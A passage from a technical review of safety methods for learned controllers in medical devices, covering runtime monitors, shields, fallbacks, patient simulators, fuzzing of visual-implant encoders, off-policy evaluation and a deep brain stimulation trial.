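A certificate, such as a barrier function, can serve as a more precise warning. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks a certificate while the system runs instead of proving beforehand that it holds everywhere. At each step, a monitor uses a model of the system to bound the states the system could reach within a fixed time. If that region includes unsafe states, the monitor verifies the nearby part of the certificate and triggers a fail-safe if the check fails. The monitor needs the limits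 on the controller's output but not the policy itself, so capping the output in firmware could make this method possible for a network too large to verify.

The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another. Conventional verification of one certificate, a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, timed out after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. With a 16-layer certificate known to be faulty, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A lack of warnings is therefore good evidence only about the period the monitor checked.

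The method still depends on a correct system model. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the fail-safe may react too late when the system is close to the edge of its safe region.

### What gets past a safeguard

Sensing errors are the most serious problem for a pacing shield, because the shield counts time from the beats the device detects. If the electrode misses a natural beat, the shield may allow a pulse while the ventricle is recovering. If the device mistakes noise for heartbeats, the shield may not require a pulse even though the heart has stopped.

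Engineers can make the shield allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the signal. In the capacitor example, if the count could be one tick too low, the shield must require charging at a count of 7 instead of 8. This works for small errors, but it fails if the device can't tell whether the last beat came 2 or 10 ticks ago, because the specification forbids a pace at 2 ticks and requires one at 10. No shield can satisfy both requirements, so the device needs better sensing or a fallback chosen for this situation.

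A shield also can't enforce a requirement that is missing from its specification. In the experiment by Dole and colleagues, the reward included a preference for natural beats, but the shield did not, so the shield would have accepted a policy that paced just before every natural beat, as long as the policy stayed within the rate limits. Komp warns that relaxing a rule to give the policy room to learn creates new combinations of events, which designers have to check for added risk.

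Actions that are each acceptable can cause harm when they add up. Suppose a body-worn pump is allowed to give a dose whenever glucose is above 120 mg/dL, and each dose eventually lowers glucose by 15 mg/dL but has no effect for 40 minutes. Starting at 180 mg/dL, the pump could give eight permitted doses before the first one worked, and glucose would eventually fall to 60. Doctors call this insulin stacking. Cameron and colleagues' controller reduces it by subtracting a term for insulin still active in the body. A shield can similarly keep a running total of doses and block more once the total reaches a limit.

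Kwon and colleagues use predictions to prevent stacking in their simulated patients with diabetes. Their shield pairs the policy's highest-rated insulin doses with possible meals and predicts the glucose level after each combination. It penalizes any combination predicted to take glucose too high or below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit. The prediction model adapts to each patient using earlier readings. With this shield, two of the stronger algorithms gained 13–14% in time in range.

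The improvement is encouraging, but this shield gives no strict guarantee, because its penalty makes a dangerous action less likely without ruling it out. If two actions were equally likely and one received a penalty of 5 on the shield's scale, the policy would still choose the penalized action about 0.7% of the time. The team also turned off the predictive check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there could cause repeated, unnecessary corrections. In that range the original policy decides alone, even though the patient's glucose may already be too low.

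Neither a budget nor a prediction helps with harm that the device can't measure. A brain stimulator could slowly worsen a patient's mood through thousands of permitted amplitude changes, and its shield would have no reading to act on. Clinicians would have to find the problem at follow-up visits.

A shield calculated in advance needs little energy. For Komp's largest single-chamber pacemaker, a table of allowed actions would take up about a kilobyte. Running the look-ahead calculation inside the implant would take much more energy. A 10-watt processor would use 0.16 joules for a 16-millisecond check, so one check a second would average 160 milliwatts, far more than an implant can spare. Specialized chips could reduce this power use, but it is probably more practical to do the calculation before surgery and store the result.

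### Choosing the fallback

A fallback has to be safe in the state the patient is in when it takes over, and it can't rely on whatever has just failed. Switching the device off is often the wrong choice.

Temporarily stopping a body-worn insulin pump can be the right response. The simplest automated systems stop the pump when glucose is very low, and later designs stop it when they predict a low. Stopping the pump can prevent seizures overnight, but a long interruption can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, so the pump has to start again in time. Stopping also doesn't remove the insulin already in the body, so when glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, Kwon and colleagues' shield calls for carbohydrates, for example 15 grams, as well as blocking all insulin. This rule doesn't use the prediction model, so it still works if the model is wrong.

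For deep brain stimulation, a fixed setting that the patient has already tolerated is a sensible fallback. Percept has such a setting, and it needs no beta signal. Switching to it may bring back side effects that adaptive stimulation had reduced, but stopping stimulation abruptly could bring back severe symptoms.

Stopping a pacemaker could kill a patient who depends on it. If only the learned policy has failed, the device can fall back on the standard timers, which engineers can verify in advance, as Jiang and colleagues did. But the timers rely on the same sensed beats as the policy. If sensing fails, the device has to pace at a fixed rate, as many pacemakers already do when they detect continuous electrical noise. If the heart is also beating on its own, some of these pulses may come at a dangerous moment. That risk is worth taking for a patient with no reliable heartbeat, but maybe not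 for one whose heart pauses only occasionally, so two patients with the same pacemaker may need different fallbacks.

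## What can simulated patients and stress tests show?

Engineers test a pacemaker's fallback on a patient model because they cannot stop a patient's heart to find out whether it works. In simulation, they can test the learned policy, its shield and the fallback together in situations too dangerous or too rare for a trial. One bad run shows that a controller can fail in the model, but good runs are harder to interpret because their value depends on how closely the model resembles a patient and how the engineers chose the test cases.

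### Models of the heart, the brain and blood glucose

Heart models for pacemaker testing mostly represent timing. They describe the heart's conduction system as a network of points that fire and paths that delay the signal, with a recovery time after each firing. Cardiologists can measure these delays with catheters, so engineers can fit a model to a particular rhythm disorder. The random heart model that Jiang and colleagues used in their 2012 proof needs very little fitting, because it allows a natural beat at almost any moment. Timing models leave out blood pressure and the force of each contraction, so engineers can use them to find a pulse at the wrong time but not to predict whether the patient would faint.

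Models for DBS represent the firing of nerve cells. Gao, Naumann and colleagues describe one such model in *Model-Based Design of Closed Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controller using Reinforcement Learning*. It has four connected regions: the subthalamic nucleus, the two parts of the globus pallidus, and the thalamus, which also receives pulses from the cortex. Simulating ten neurons per region gave nearly the same results as simulating far more. Earlier experiments had checked the model against live rats.

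The model provides two stand-ins for symptoms, beta power and an error index. Every neuron in the thalamus should fire exactly once within 25 milliseconds of each pulse from the cortex, and the index is the fraction of these expected responses that are missing or repeated. If ten neurons receive 30 pulses each and 45 of the 300 expected responses are missing or repeated, the index is 0.15. The simulated stimulator receives this index directly, but a real one could not measure it with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or globus pallidus. The model also has no muscles, so it cannot show whether a tremor stops.

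The most established patient model is for body-worn insulin pumps, not implants. The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children with type 1 diabetes. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a version with 13 differential equations and 36 parameters per patient. The developers drew the parameters at random from distributions meant to match real patients. In *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, Dalla Man and Cobelli (2009) also included the errors of commercial glucose sensors and the small steps in which pumps deliver insulin.

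According to *CarbMetSim*, the developers of the UVA/Padova simulator fitted its underlying glucose model to 204 people without diabetes and 14 with type 2 diabetes, so they had to adapt it to type 1. Early versions also ignored the time of day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner (*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*). Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) added daily variation in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, the simulator still omits physical activity, which can lower glucose sharply.

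### What FDA accepted

In 2008, FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of closed-loop insulin control. The University of Virginia announced that researchers could begin testing an artificial pancreas in people based on simulation alone, which cut the development time from several years to six months. *In silico preclinical trials* (Patek, Bequette and colleagues, 2009) then set out guidelines for simulation tests that could support a request to begin testing in people.

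FDA accepted the simulator, but not as a substitute for human trials, and it did not approve every controller that performs well in it. Later papers often obscure these limits by calling the simulator "FDA-approved". *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) uses that description and credits the simulator with extremely high clinical relevance and reliability. The paper tested an RL-based controller on 20 virtual patients from an open-source copy, which FDA's acceptance of the original does not automatically cover.

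The 2008 version also underestimated how often glucose falls too low, which is a serious flaw. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that low glucose was much more frequent in closed-loop trials in patients than in the simulator. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe a revision that changed how the model represents insulin's action at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

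The FDA's decision was still reasonable, because the next step was a clinical trial in which staff could treat low glucose. The same simulation would have been poor evidence for letting patients sleep at home with an untested controller. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients. It recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and for ruling out bad designs.

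### Choosing the test cases

According to the same review, the simulator runs a day of closed-loop control in less than two seconds. At that speed, one computer could simulate about 118 years of a patient's life in a day. Even so, engineers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible meals, sensor errors and patients.

In random simulation, engineers draw these conditions from distributions meant to match everyday use. Of the three methods, only this one directly supports a claim about the failure rate, such as the 3/n bound. But it rarely produces unusual combinations of conditions. Engineers can add some of these by hand, and *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* suggests lost sensor data, large calibration errors and unannounced meals.

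Falsification uses the margins of signal temporal logic to search for failures. Suppose a simulated pump must keep glucose above 70 mg/dL, and the patient receives insulin for an announced 60-gram meal but eats less. If the patient eats 40 grams, the lowest glucose is 88, so the margin is 18. At 25 grams, the margin is 8. Because the margin shrinks with the meal, the search tries smaller meals, and at 10 grams glucose falls to 68, which breaks the rule. Random tests would soon find this failure too, but falsification has a large advantage when a failure occurs only if a small meal, a sensor error and a badly timed dose coincide.

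A falsification program's search works best when small changes to the input produce small changes in the margin. But in a pacemaker, moving a beat by one millisecond can put it just outside the refractory period, which restarts the timers and changes the next pulse. The margin may therefore not indicate that the search is close to a failure.

Coverage-guided fuzzing does not rely on the margin alone. Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a program repeatedly alters an input until the software under test crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that produces new behaviour, even if that behaviour is safe, and builds later tests from it.

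### Electrical limits for visual implants

*Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to visual implants, which stimulate the retina or the visual cortex so that a blind person sees spots of light. In these designs, a neural network called an encoder turns each camera image into electrical pulses. The encoders were trained mainly to reduce the difference between the target image and the image that a model predicts the person would see, and they are not RL policies. Patients may soon depend on such networks. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026) reports that a deep-learning model designed stimulation for a blind participant with temporary electrodes in the visual cortex.

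The retinal encoder sets the amplitude, frequency and pulse duration on each of 225 electrodes, while the cortical encoder sets only the amplitude on each of 60. Downing and colleagues checked the outputs against four limits taken from published work, FDA specifications and advice from clinical experts.

| Requirement | Formula | Retina | Cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pulse fits its period | 2p ≤ 1000/f | Depends on the output | Always met |
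| Charge per electrode | p × a | At most 628 nC | At most 20.4 nC |
| Total current | Sum of all a | At most 6 mA | At most 3.6 mA |
| Active electrodes | Number with a > 0 | At most 100 | At most 30 |

Here p is the duration of each phase in milliseconds, f is the frequency in hertz and a is the amplitude in microamps. The factor of 2 accounts for the two phases of opposite polarity in each pulse. At 200 Hz the period is 5 milliseconds, so a phase longer than 2.5 milliseconds is physically impossible.

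Multiplying milliseconds by microamps gives charge in nanocoulombs (nC). A phase of 0.3 milliseconds at 380 microamps delivers 114 nC, which is 14% above an illustrative limit of 100 nC. That charge is well within the retinal limit but more than five times the cortical limit. The safe charge depends on the size of the electrode, so engineers can't copy a limit from one implant to another. They also have to check the total current across the array. If 16 retinal electrodes each deliver 380 microamps, every electrode meets its charge limit, but the total of 6.08 mA is too high.

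### How the fuzzer searches

The fuzzer starts with a set of seed images. It picks one and makes ten altered copies, for example by rotating it, blurring it or adding noise. The encoder turns each copy into pulses, and the fuzzer records every image whose pulses break a limit. If a copy also increases coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds so that later copies can be made from it.

The team compared eleven coverage measures. Five track neurons inside the network, and the other six, which are new, use only the network's inputs and outputs. Most of them divide a range of values into intervals and count how many the tests have reached.

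| Coverage measure | What counts as new |
|---|---|
| N-NC | A neuron exceeds a fixed threshold |
| N-KMNC | A neuron's value reaches a new interval |
| N-NBC | A neuron leaves its range from training, in either direction |
| N-SNAC | A neuron exceeds its maximum from training |
| N-TKNC | A neuron is among the most active in its layer |
| VO-KMVP | The ratio of an output to its limit reaches a new interval |
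| VO-KMVP-V | The same, but only for ratios of at least 1 |
| VO-VCC | A limit changes between met and broken |
| VO-KMOC | An amplitude, frequency or duration reaches a new interval |
| I-KMIC | A pixel's brightness reaches a new interval |
| I-Div-Approx | A visual feature of the image reaches a new interval |

For VO-KMVP, the 114 nC pulse is 1.14 times the illustrative limit. With intervals 0.2 wide, that ratio falls between 1.0 and 1.2. If no earlier image had put that electrode in this interval, the new image would become a seed.

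Four simpler strategies served as baselines. One altered only the original seeds, another kept every altered image, a third used completely random images, and the fourth kept altering the seed that had produced the most violations.

### What the fuzzer found

Each strategy had the same computing time. The team started from six sets of seeds, three from the encoder's training data and three from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The main score gave equal weight to the number of violations and their diversity. Diversity had to count because one baseline, which kept altering the worst seed, found by far the most violations, but nearly all of them were variations of the same fault.

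VO-KMVP and VO-KMOC had the best combined scores. The rankings stayed the same when the team lowered each limit by 10% to represent more sensitive patients. The scores with a lower charge limit were:

| Strategy | Retina | Cortex |
|---|---|---|
| VO-KMVP | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| VO-KMOC | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| VO-KMVP-V | 0.58 | – |
| Random images | 0.49 | – |
| Keep every altered image | – | 0.91 |
| N-NC | 0.32 | 0.41 |

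Guidance made a large difference for the retinal encoder. For the cortical encoder, keeping every altered image worked almost as well as the best coverage measures, so the evidence for guidance is much weaker there. N-NC did badly on both encoders, which suggests that activating more of a network's neurons is a poor way to find unsafe pulses.

The retinal encoder also shows how an ordinary test can mislead. None of its 10,000 test images produced a physically impossible pulse, but fuzzing found such pulses. The fuzzer also tried images unlike those in the test set. Even for similar images, by the rule of three, the test only puts an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of impossible pulses. At that rate, a camera taking 30 images a second could trigger one about every two minutes.

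### Penalties during training

The original retinal encoder produced more than 500,000 violations of the timing and charge limits. Downing and colleagues plot the counts for the other encoders as bar charts and describe the main differences. They used VO-KMVP to compare variants from earlier work, some of them trained with penalties for unsafe outputs. The image error in the table measures how far the predicted image is from the target, so lower is better.

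| Encoder | Image error | Violations compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal baseline | 0.0625 | – |
| Penalty on pulse duration | 0.0703 | Fewer overall, but more of total current |
| Penalty on frequency | 0.0537 | Fewer overall |
| Both penalties | 0.0592 | Fewer overall, but more of charge |
| Hard cap on frequency | 0.0628 | Largest drop in impossible pulses |
| Cortical baseline | 0.074 | – |
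| Penalty on active neighbouring electrodes | 0.083 | Fewer with too many active electrodes |
| Training model in which neighbours amplify each other | 0.088 | Fewer with too many active electrodes |

The frequency penalty improved both safety and image quality, so the two don't always conflict. But reducing one kind of violation sometimes increased another, and neither cortical variant eliminated unsafe outputs. The experiment leaves open whether retraining an encoder on the images the fuzzer found would remove the faults.

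Counts of violations can exaggerate the danger. The cortical encoder has a built-in maximum of 21.76 nC per electrode, 6.7% above the safety limit, so all of its charge violations are small. Engineers could prevent them by lowering the maximum to 20.4 nC. The team classified violations as marginal, moderate or catastrophic, with cutoffs at 5% and 30% above a limit, but acknowledged that the clinical effects at each level are unknown.

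### Faults hidden by firmware

Visual implants typically rely on firmware to clip, rescale or drop unsafe pulses. Downing and colleagues agree that this prevents immediate harm, but they object that it hides whether the encoder was safe and so keeps developers from improving the encoder.

Clipping can also turn a safety fault into a treatment fault. Suppose a retinal encoder's output totals 9 mA and the firmware scales it down to 6 mA. Every electrode then delivers a third less current, and part of the image may disappear. In DBS, a faulty policy might constantly output 6 mA when the firmware allows only 4 mA. The patient would receive 4 mA the whole time, and the records would show steady, permitted stimulation even though the device had stopped adapting. Developers can detect both faults if the device records both the network's output and the delivered pulse.

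### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no faults is weak evidence of safety unless it was likely to find any that existed. Fuzzing and falsification deliberately search for bad cases, so their results don't measure how often patients would experience failures. If a fuzzer finds violations in 2% of altered images, the rate in daily life could be much lower or much higher.

Even with a coverage score of 100%, the fuzzer could miss a violation of the total-current limit, because a violation depends on the combination of outputs and VO-KMOC counts each output's intervals separately. The retinal encoder has 675 outputs, so dividing each into ten intervals gives 6,750 intervals to cover. Each image places each output in one of its ten intervals, so as few as ten images could in principle cover them all. There are 10⁶⁷⁵ possible combinations of intervals.

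Engineers can test a search for failures by planting faults of known size. If the search finds 19 of 20 planted faults but none in the original controller, that is stronger evidence that the original is sound than if it had found only two of the planted faults. But the planted faults have to resemble real ones, and engineers may not think of the kind that matters.

The search also has to suit the controller. An encoder handles one image at a time, but a pacemaker can fail because of a sequence of beats. Downing and colleagues say that such applications may need different ways of altering the test inputs. For a pacemaker, a fuzzer could move, remove or add beats and keep any sequence that puts the timers in a new combination of states. The charge limits transfer more easily to DBS.

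### A real device with a simulated body

Software simulations can miss faults in the device itself, such as a late pulse or a rounding error that changes a decision. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a physical device to a simulated body that responds in real time. *In Silico Evaluation Platform for Artificial Pancreatic beta-Cell Development* (Dassau, Palerm and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator of this kind for insulin control.

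Gao and colleagues put their brain model on a chip with configurable circuits. A stimulator read the chip's signals and sent pulses back. Their RL controller used 70% less energy than common periodic stimulation while reducing the model's stand-ins for symptoms. But a separate computing module ran the learning algorithm and sent the chosen pattern to the stimulator, so the test does not show that an implant could run the policy on its own battery. The team planned to replace the chip with live animals in later tests.

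Hardware tests are slow because a simulated hour of heartbeats takes an hour. Engineers can use that time better by searching for difficult cases in software and replaying them on the device.

### When to trust a patient model

How good a model needs to be depends on the decision it supports. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard for medical device models, V&V 40, therefore calls for stronger evidence when the risk is higher. Engineers first state the question and the model's role in answering it. They then judge the risk from how heavily the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could cause.

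In this standard, verification means checking that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation means comparing its predictions with measurements. Engineers must also show that these comparisons are relevant to the planned use. FDA's 2023 guidance on computational modelling takes a similar approach. It covers models based on physical or physiological principles and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it can help engineers justify a heart simulator but not the neural network they test on it.

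The evidence supporting a simulation model may not be relevant to how the model is used, particularly when testing learned controllers. A glucose model may match data from patients on ordinary doses but be wrong about the effects of the unusual doses that a learned policy tries. Similarly, the rat experiments support using the basal ganglia model to study beta activity, but they are weak evidence about whether a person's tremor would improve.

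Training and testing on the same simulator can hide these errors. Low glucose was too rare in the 2008 glucose simulator, so training there would have made large insulin doses look safer than they were. The resulting policy would also have scored well when tested there, because the test would have had the same flaw. Testing on new virtual patients, as Kwon and colleagues did, changes the parameters but does not correct any errors in the equations.

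A better test uses a simulator with different equations and data. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* tested its controller on 99 virtual patients from a simulator that includes exercise. Another team had built that simulator from data on 20 people. The two models' parameters did not correspond, so the researchers had to estimate new ones before the test. Even separate models can share a mistake, such as assuming that every pacing pulse makes the heart contract.

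## What can patient data and trials in patients show?

Recordings from patients contain the body's actual response to each pulse, so engineers don't need a patient model to simulate it. But they contain responses only to the treatment those patients received. Engineers can use the recordings to train a new policy and estimate how well it would work, but then they have to try it in people. A group at Duke University has done all of this for deep brain stimulation.

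### Learning from recorded treatment

Offline RL trains a policy on records of past treatment. Each record holds what the device sensed, the action it took, the reward, and what it sensed next, which is enough to apply the Q-learning formula. The policy's mistakes can't harm patients during training because it doesn't control a device until later.

The drawback of offline RL is that no new experience corrects a wrong score. Suppose a brain stimulator's records contain 1,000 decisions at 80% of the usual amplitude and two at 30%, and beta power happened to be low after both of those. The score for 30% will be too high. In ordinary RL, the policy would try 30%, beta power would rise and the score would drop. Offline, the score stays too high and the policy keeps choosing 30%. If an amplitude never occurs in the records, a neural network extrapolates from the ones that do, and its estimate may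 be badly wrong. Training makes these errors worse because it favours the action with the highest score, which is often the most overestimated.

Some algorithms, such as conservative Q-learning, lower the scores of actions that are rare in the records. The policy then stays close to past treatment, which is safer but limits how much it can improve on that treatment.

Engineers can also vary the treatment they record. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) started with a controller that chose stimulation amplitudes at random between a safety minimum and the patient's usual constant setting. They also varied the patients' activity and medication. A few seconds of weak stimulation may bring back a tremor, but random delays in a pacemaker would be much harder to justify. Records from ordinary pacemakers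 are a poor substitute because their rules nearly always produce the same action in the same situation.

Records of doctors' decisions can also mislead if doctors raise the amplitude when a patient is getting worse. High amplitudes will then seem to cause bad outcomes unless the records include the reason for the change. The Duke group largely avoided this problem because software chose the amplitudes, either at random or from the recorded brain signal.

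### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data recorded under a different one. Suppose the recorded policy chose high stimulation 80% of the time, with an outcome of 1.0, and low stimulation 20% of the time, with an outcome of 0.6. The new policy reverses these percentages, so its true average outcome is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

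Importance sampling estimates this average by weighting each record. The weight is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. High stimulation gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and low stimulation gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. With eight high records and two low ones, the estimate is

(8 × 0.25 × 1.0 + 2 × 4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.68

This is correct, but the two low records supply 71% of the total. Ten records will contain exactly two low ones only about 30% of the time, and any other number changes the estimate a lot. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records.

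| Low records out of ten | Chance | Estimate | Estimate with normalized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Normalizing helps, but not when the records contain no low stimulation. The estimate is then the average outcome of high stimulation, and nothing in the calculation shows that it is wrong.

The weights multiply when a treatment involves a series of decisions. Over ten decisions, a record with low stimulation every time gets a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, but the old policy would produce such a record only about once in ten million attempts. Most estimates would therefore include no such record, and any that did would depend almost completely on it. A ten-minute session with a decision every two seconds has 300 decisions, so a record with low stimulation throughout would get a weight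 of 4³⁰⁰, a number with 181 digits.

### Replacing the patient with a learned model

In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Learning-based Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers* (2022), Gao, Schmidt and colleagues at Duke avoided these weights by training a neural network to predict the next brain state and reward from the current state and action. They ran each new policy on this network and averaged the rewards. The resulting estimates are only as good as the network's predictions.

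The 2022 test used the basal ganglia model that Gao, Naumann and colleagues had used, instead of patients. The team recorded 12,000 steps from four partly trained policies and used those steps to estimate the returns (total rewards) of 20 other policies. They did this for policies that set the pattern of pulses and again for policies that set the frequency. They then ran every policy on the model to find its actual return. The learned network's estimates had smaller errors than those from two forms of importance sampling and ranked the policies more accurately, especially with at least 9,000 steps.

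The test was easier than a real evaluation would be. Sixteen of the 20 policies were mixtures in which one of the recorded policies made between 20% and 80% of the decisions, so much of their behaviour was already in the data. The team also set the discount factor γ to 0.5. Each step lasted two seconds, so a reward 20 seconds ahead counted for only about 0.1% of its value. Good estimates under these conditions are weak evidence that the method can predict the effects of an hour of stimulation.

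A second experiment made the basal ganglia model available for only one training episode in five, to imitate a patient who visits the clinic occasionally. Choosing among four candidate policies by their estimated returns worked better than choosing at random. This is probably the most practical use of off-policy evaluation, because a poor estimate wastes a session but doesn't result in a policy running unsupervised in a patient.

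### Fifteen hours in four patients

The 2023 study tested RL policies in four people with Parkinson's disease. Each had a research-only Medtronic implant, the Summit RC+S, with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus. Each patient came to the clinic about once a month, and the team tested two to four policies per visit in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. Between visits, the team trained new policies on that patient's records or adjusted the best existing ones.

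Every two seconds, the policy read the last ten measurements of beta activity and set the stimulation amplitude to between 0 and 100% of the patient's constant setting. The reward was −0.3 times this fraction, with a further −1 if beta activity was at or above a threshold. If beta activity stayed below the threshold, full stimulation therefore earned −0.3 and half stimulation earned −0.15.

If beta activity stays above the threshold at every amplitude, this reward is −1.3 for full stimulation and −1 for no stimulation. The policy would then learn to switch stimulation off, even if the stimulation was controlling a tremor that beta activity doesn't reflect.

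The policy ran on a tablet, which received brain signals from the implant over Bluetooth and sent back the new amplitude. The original network had layers of 400 and 300 neurons, and the team also trained a smaller one, with layers of 20 and 10, to imitate it. The smaller network needs about 410 multiplications per decision. It is similar in size to the glucose predictor that Bagheri and colleagues partly verified, so some formal proofs about it might be feasible.

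Several safeguards limited the risk. The policy could never exceed the amplitude that clinicians had already chosen for constant stimulation, and clinical experts supervised every session. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a related paper from the same group, adds that clinicians set a safe range for the amplitude and screened the policies before extensive testing.

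The four patients spent the following times on each controller:

| Patient | Constant DBS (min) | Original RL (min) | Small RL network (min) | No stimulation (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 97 | 97 | 36 |
| 2 | 145 | 80 | 182 | 52 |
| 3 | 135 | 115 | 115 | 39 |
| 4 | 124 | 119 | 98 | 48 |

The RL policies ran for 903 minutes in total, or about 15 hours.

### Symptoms and energy

Gao and colleagues measured symptoms in three ways. Near the end of each session, the patient opened and closed a hand as fast as possible for ten seconds while a sensor recorded the speed. The patient also rated the treatment from 1 to 10. A smartwatch measured the share of the session in which the patient had at least a mild tremor.

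Both RL networks used significantly less stimulation energy than constant DBS in every patient, with savings of 20% to 55%. Most comparisons of symptoms, ratings and beta activity showed no statistically significant difference. The team concludes that the RL policies were "non-inferior" to constant stimulation.

That conclusion is too strong. To show non-inferiority, researchers normally decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then show that the true loss is probably smaller. Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence, especially with few sessions. Suppose a patient has ten sessions with each controller and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If RL lowered the average rating by one point, a standard test would miss the loss about seven times in ten.

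Most results from the sessions without stimulation differed significantly from those under constant DBS, so the measurements could detect a complete loss of treatment, but not necessarily a modest one. All four patients took medication before testing, which may also have hidden some differences. The team reports no blinding, so the patients' expectations could have influenced their ratings.

The energy saving is convincing but unsurprising, because the policy could only match or reduce the constant amplitude, so any change it made saved stimulation energy. The study did not compare the policy with a slightly lower constant amplitude or a hand-written adaptive rule. According to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the Duke trial also tested a rule-based controller that adjusted stimulation using beta power, and this controller achieved similar clinical results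 with less power. The evidence therefore supports adaptive stimulation more than learning the policy by RL.

The saving also excludes the energy needed to run the controller. In a battery test, the whole system, including the tablet, ran for 227 minutes with the original network, 220 with the small one, and 247 with a controller that chose amplitudes at random. The team plans further work to make the networks suitable for implants.

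### Did the estimates match the patients?

For the patients, the team extended the learned model to predict symptom scores at the end of a session. The 2022 version fed each predicted brain state back in to predict the next, so errors accumulated over a long session. The new version instead carries forward a memory of the whole session.

For each patient, the team estimated the returns of six policies and compared the estimates with the results in the clinic. The new model generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling and a more advanced variant of it did, and it was better at identifying the best policy. Its average error was no worse than theirs. The team gives the exact figures only in charts, and six policies per patient is a small number for judging a ranking.

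A more serious problem in the related paper is that the training reward poorly predicted how well patients did. Gao and colleagues combined each patient's rating, hand speed and tremor into one score, with the rating counting for half, and compared this score with the training reward for six policies per patient. The correlations were −0.40, −0.48, −0.60 and −0.28, so the reward accounted for only 8% to 36% of the variation in patient scores.

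Gao and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the reward consisting only of penalties while the patient scores are positive. That doesn't explain them, because adding a constant to every reward could make all the rewards positive without changing the correlations. If the team entered penalties as negative numbers, policies with better rewards tended to give patients worse results. If they entered the size of the penalties, better rewards tended to go with better results, but the relationship was still weak. With only six policies, chance could also explain much of the relationship.

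The group therefore developed a way to estimate the patient score directly. A patient gives one score per session, so a neural network divides it among the individual decisions. The parts have to add up to the patient's score after discounting, and similar situations should get similar parts. Standard off-policy methods can then use these parts as rewards. This made the estimates more accurate for all four types of method the group tried.

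However, most of the methods were about equally good at choosing a policy, because some of the policies gave similar results. Clinicians had already excluded any policies that looked risky. This was right for the patients, but it meant the experiment could not show whether the estimates would identify a dangerous policy.

A method that ranks policies well overall can still lead to a bad choice, as a non-medical test in the same paper shows. The test compared estimated results for four policies for a computer program that tutors students. One estimation method had an average rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Yet choosing the policy it ranked first would have given a result 41% below the best policy's on average.

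### Later studies

Tests of more recent RL controllers for DBS, such as the bandit algorithm of Gupta and colleagues and the policy in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, have mostly returned to simulation. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* claims that its results support clinical viability, but those results also come from a simulated brain. Schmidt, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) of the Duke group tested adaptive DBS in patients' homes in *At home adaptive dual target deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, but they used a proportional rule instead of RL.

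A newer human study used RL without an implant. Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, stimulated the brains of 25 healthy volunteers with magnetic coils held against the head. Scalp electrodes recorded a natural brain rhythm, and the RL algorithm chose which of eight points in the rhythm's cycle should trigger the next pulse. The reward depended on how strongly a hand muscle responded. The algorithm learned over 400 trials during the session, with the goal of strengthening the response in some sessions and weakening it in others.

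When the algorithm's goal was a stronger muscle response, the response was about 38% stronger after training (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 76%). When the goal was a weaker response, the response did not change significantly immediately after training, and 30 minutes later it was significantly stronger, the opposite of the goal. Results also varied widely between sessions with the same person, and the team excluded 18 of 88 sessions, mostly because the brain rhythm was too weak to track.

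The study shows that RL can adjust a person's brain stimulation in real time. It also shows that an effect can reverse after the algorithm stops measuring it, which would matter for an implant that learns from immediate responses. It doesn't show that patients would benefit, or that the same method would be safe with electrodes inside the brain.

### What short, supervised sessions can establish

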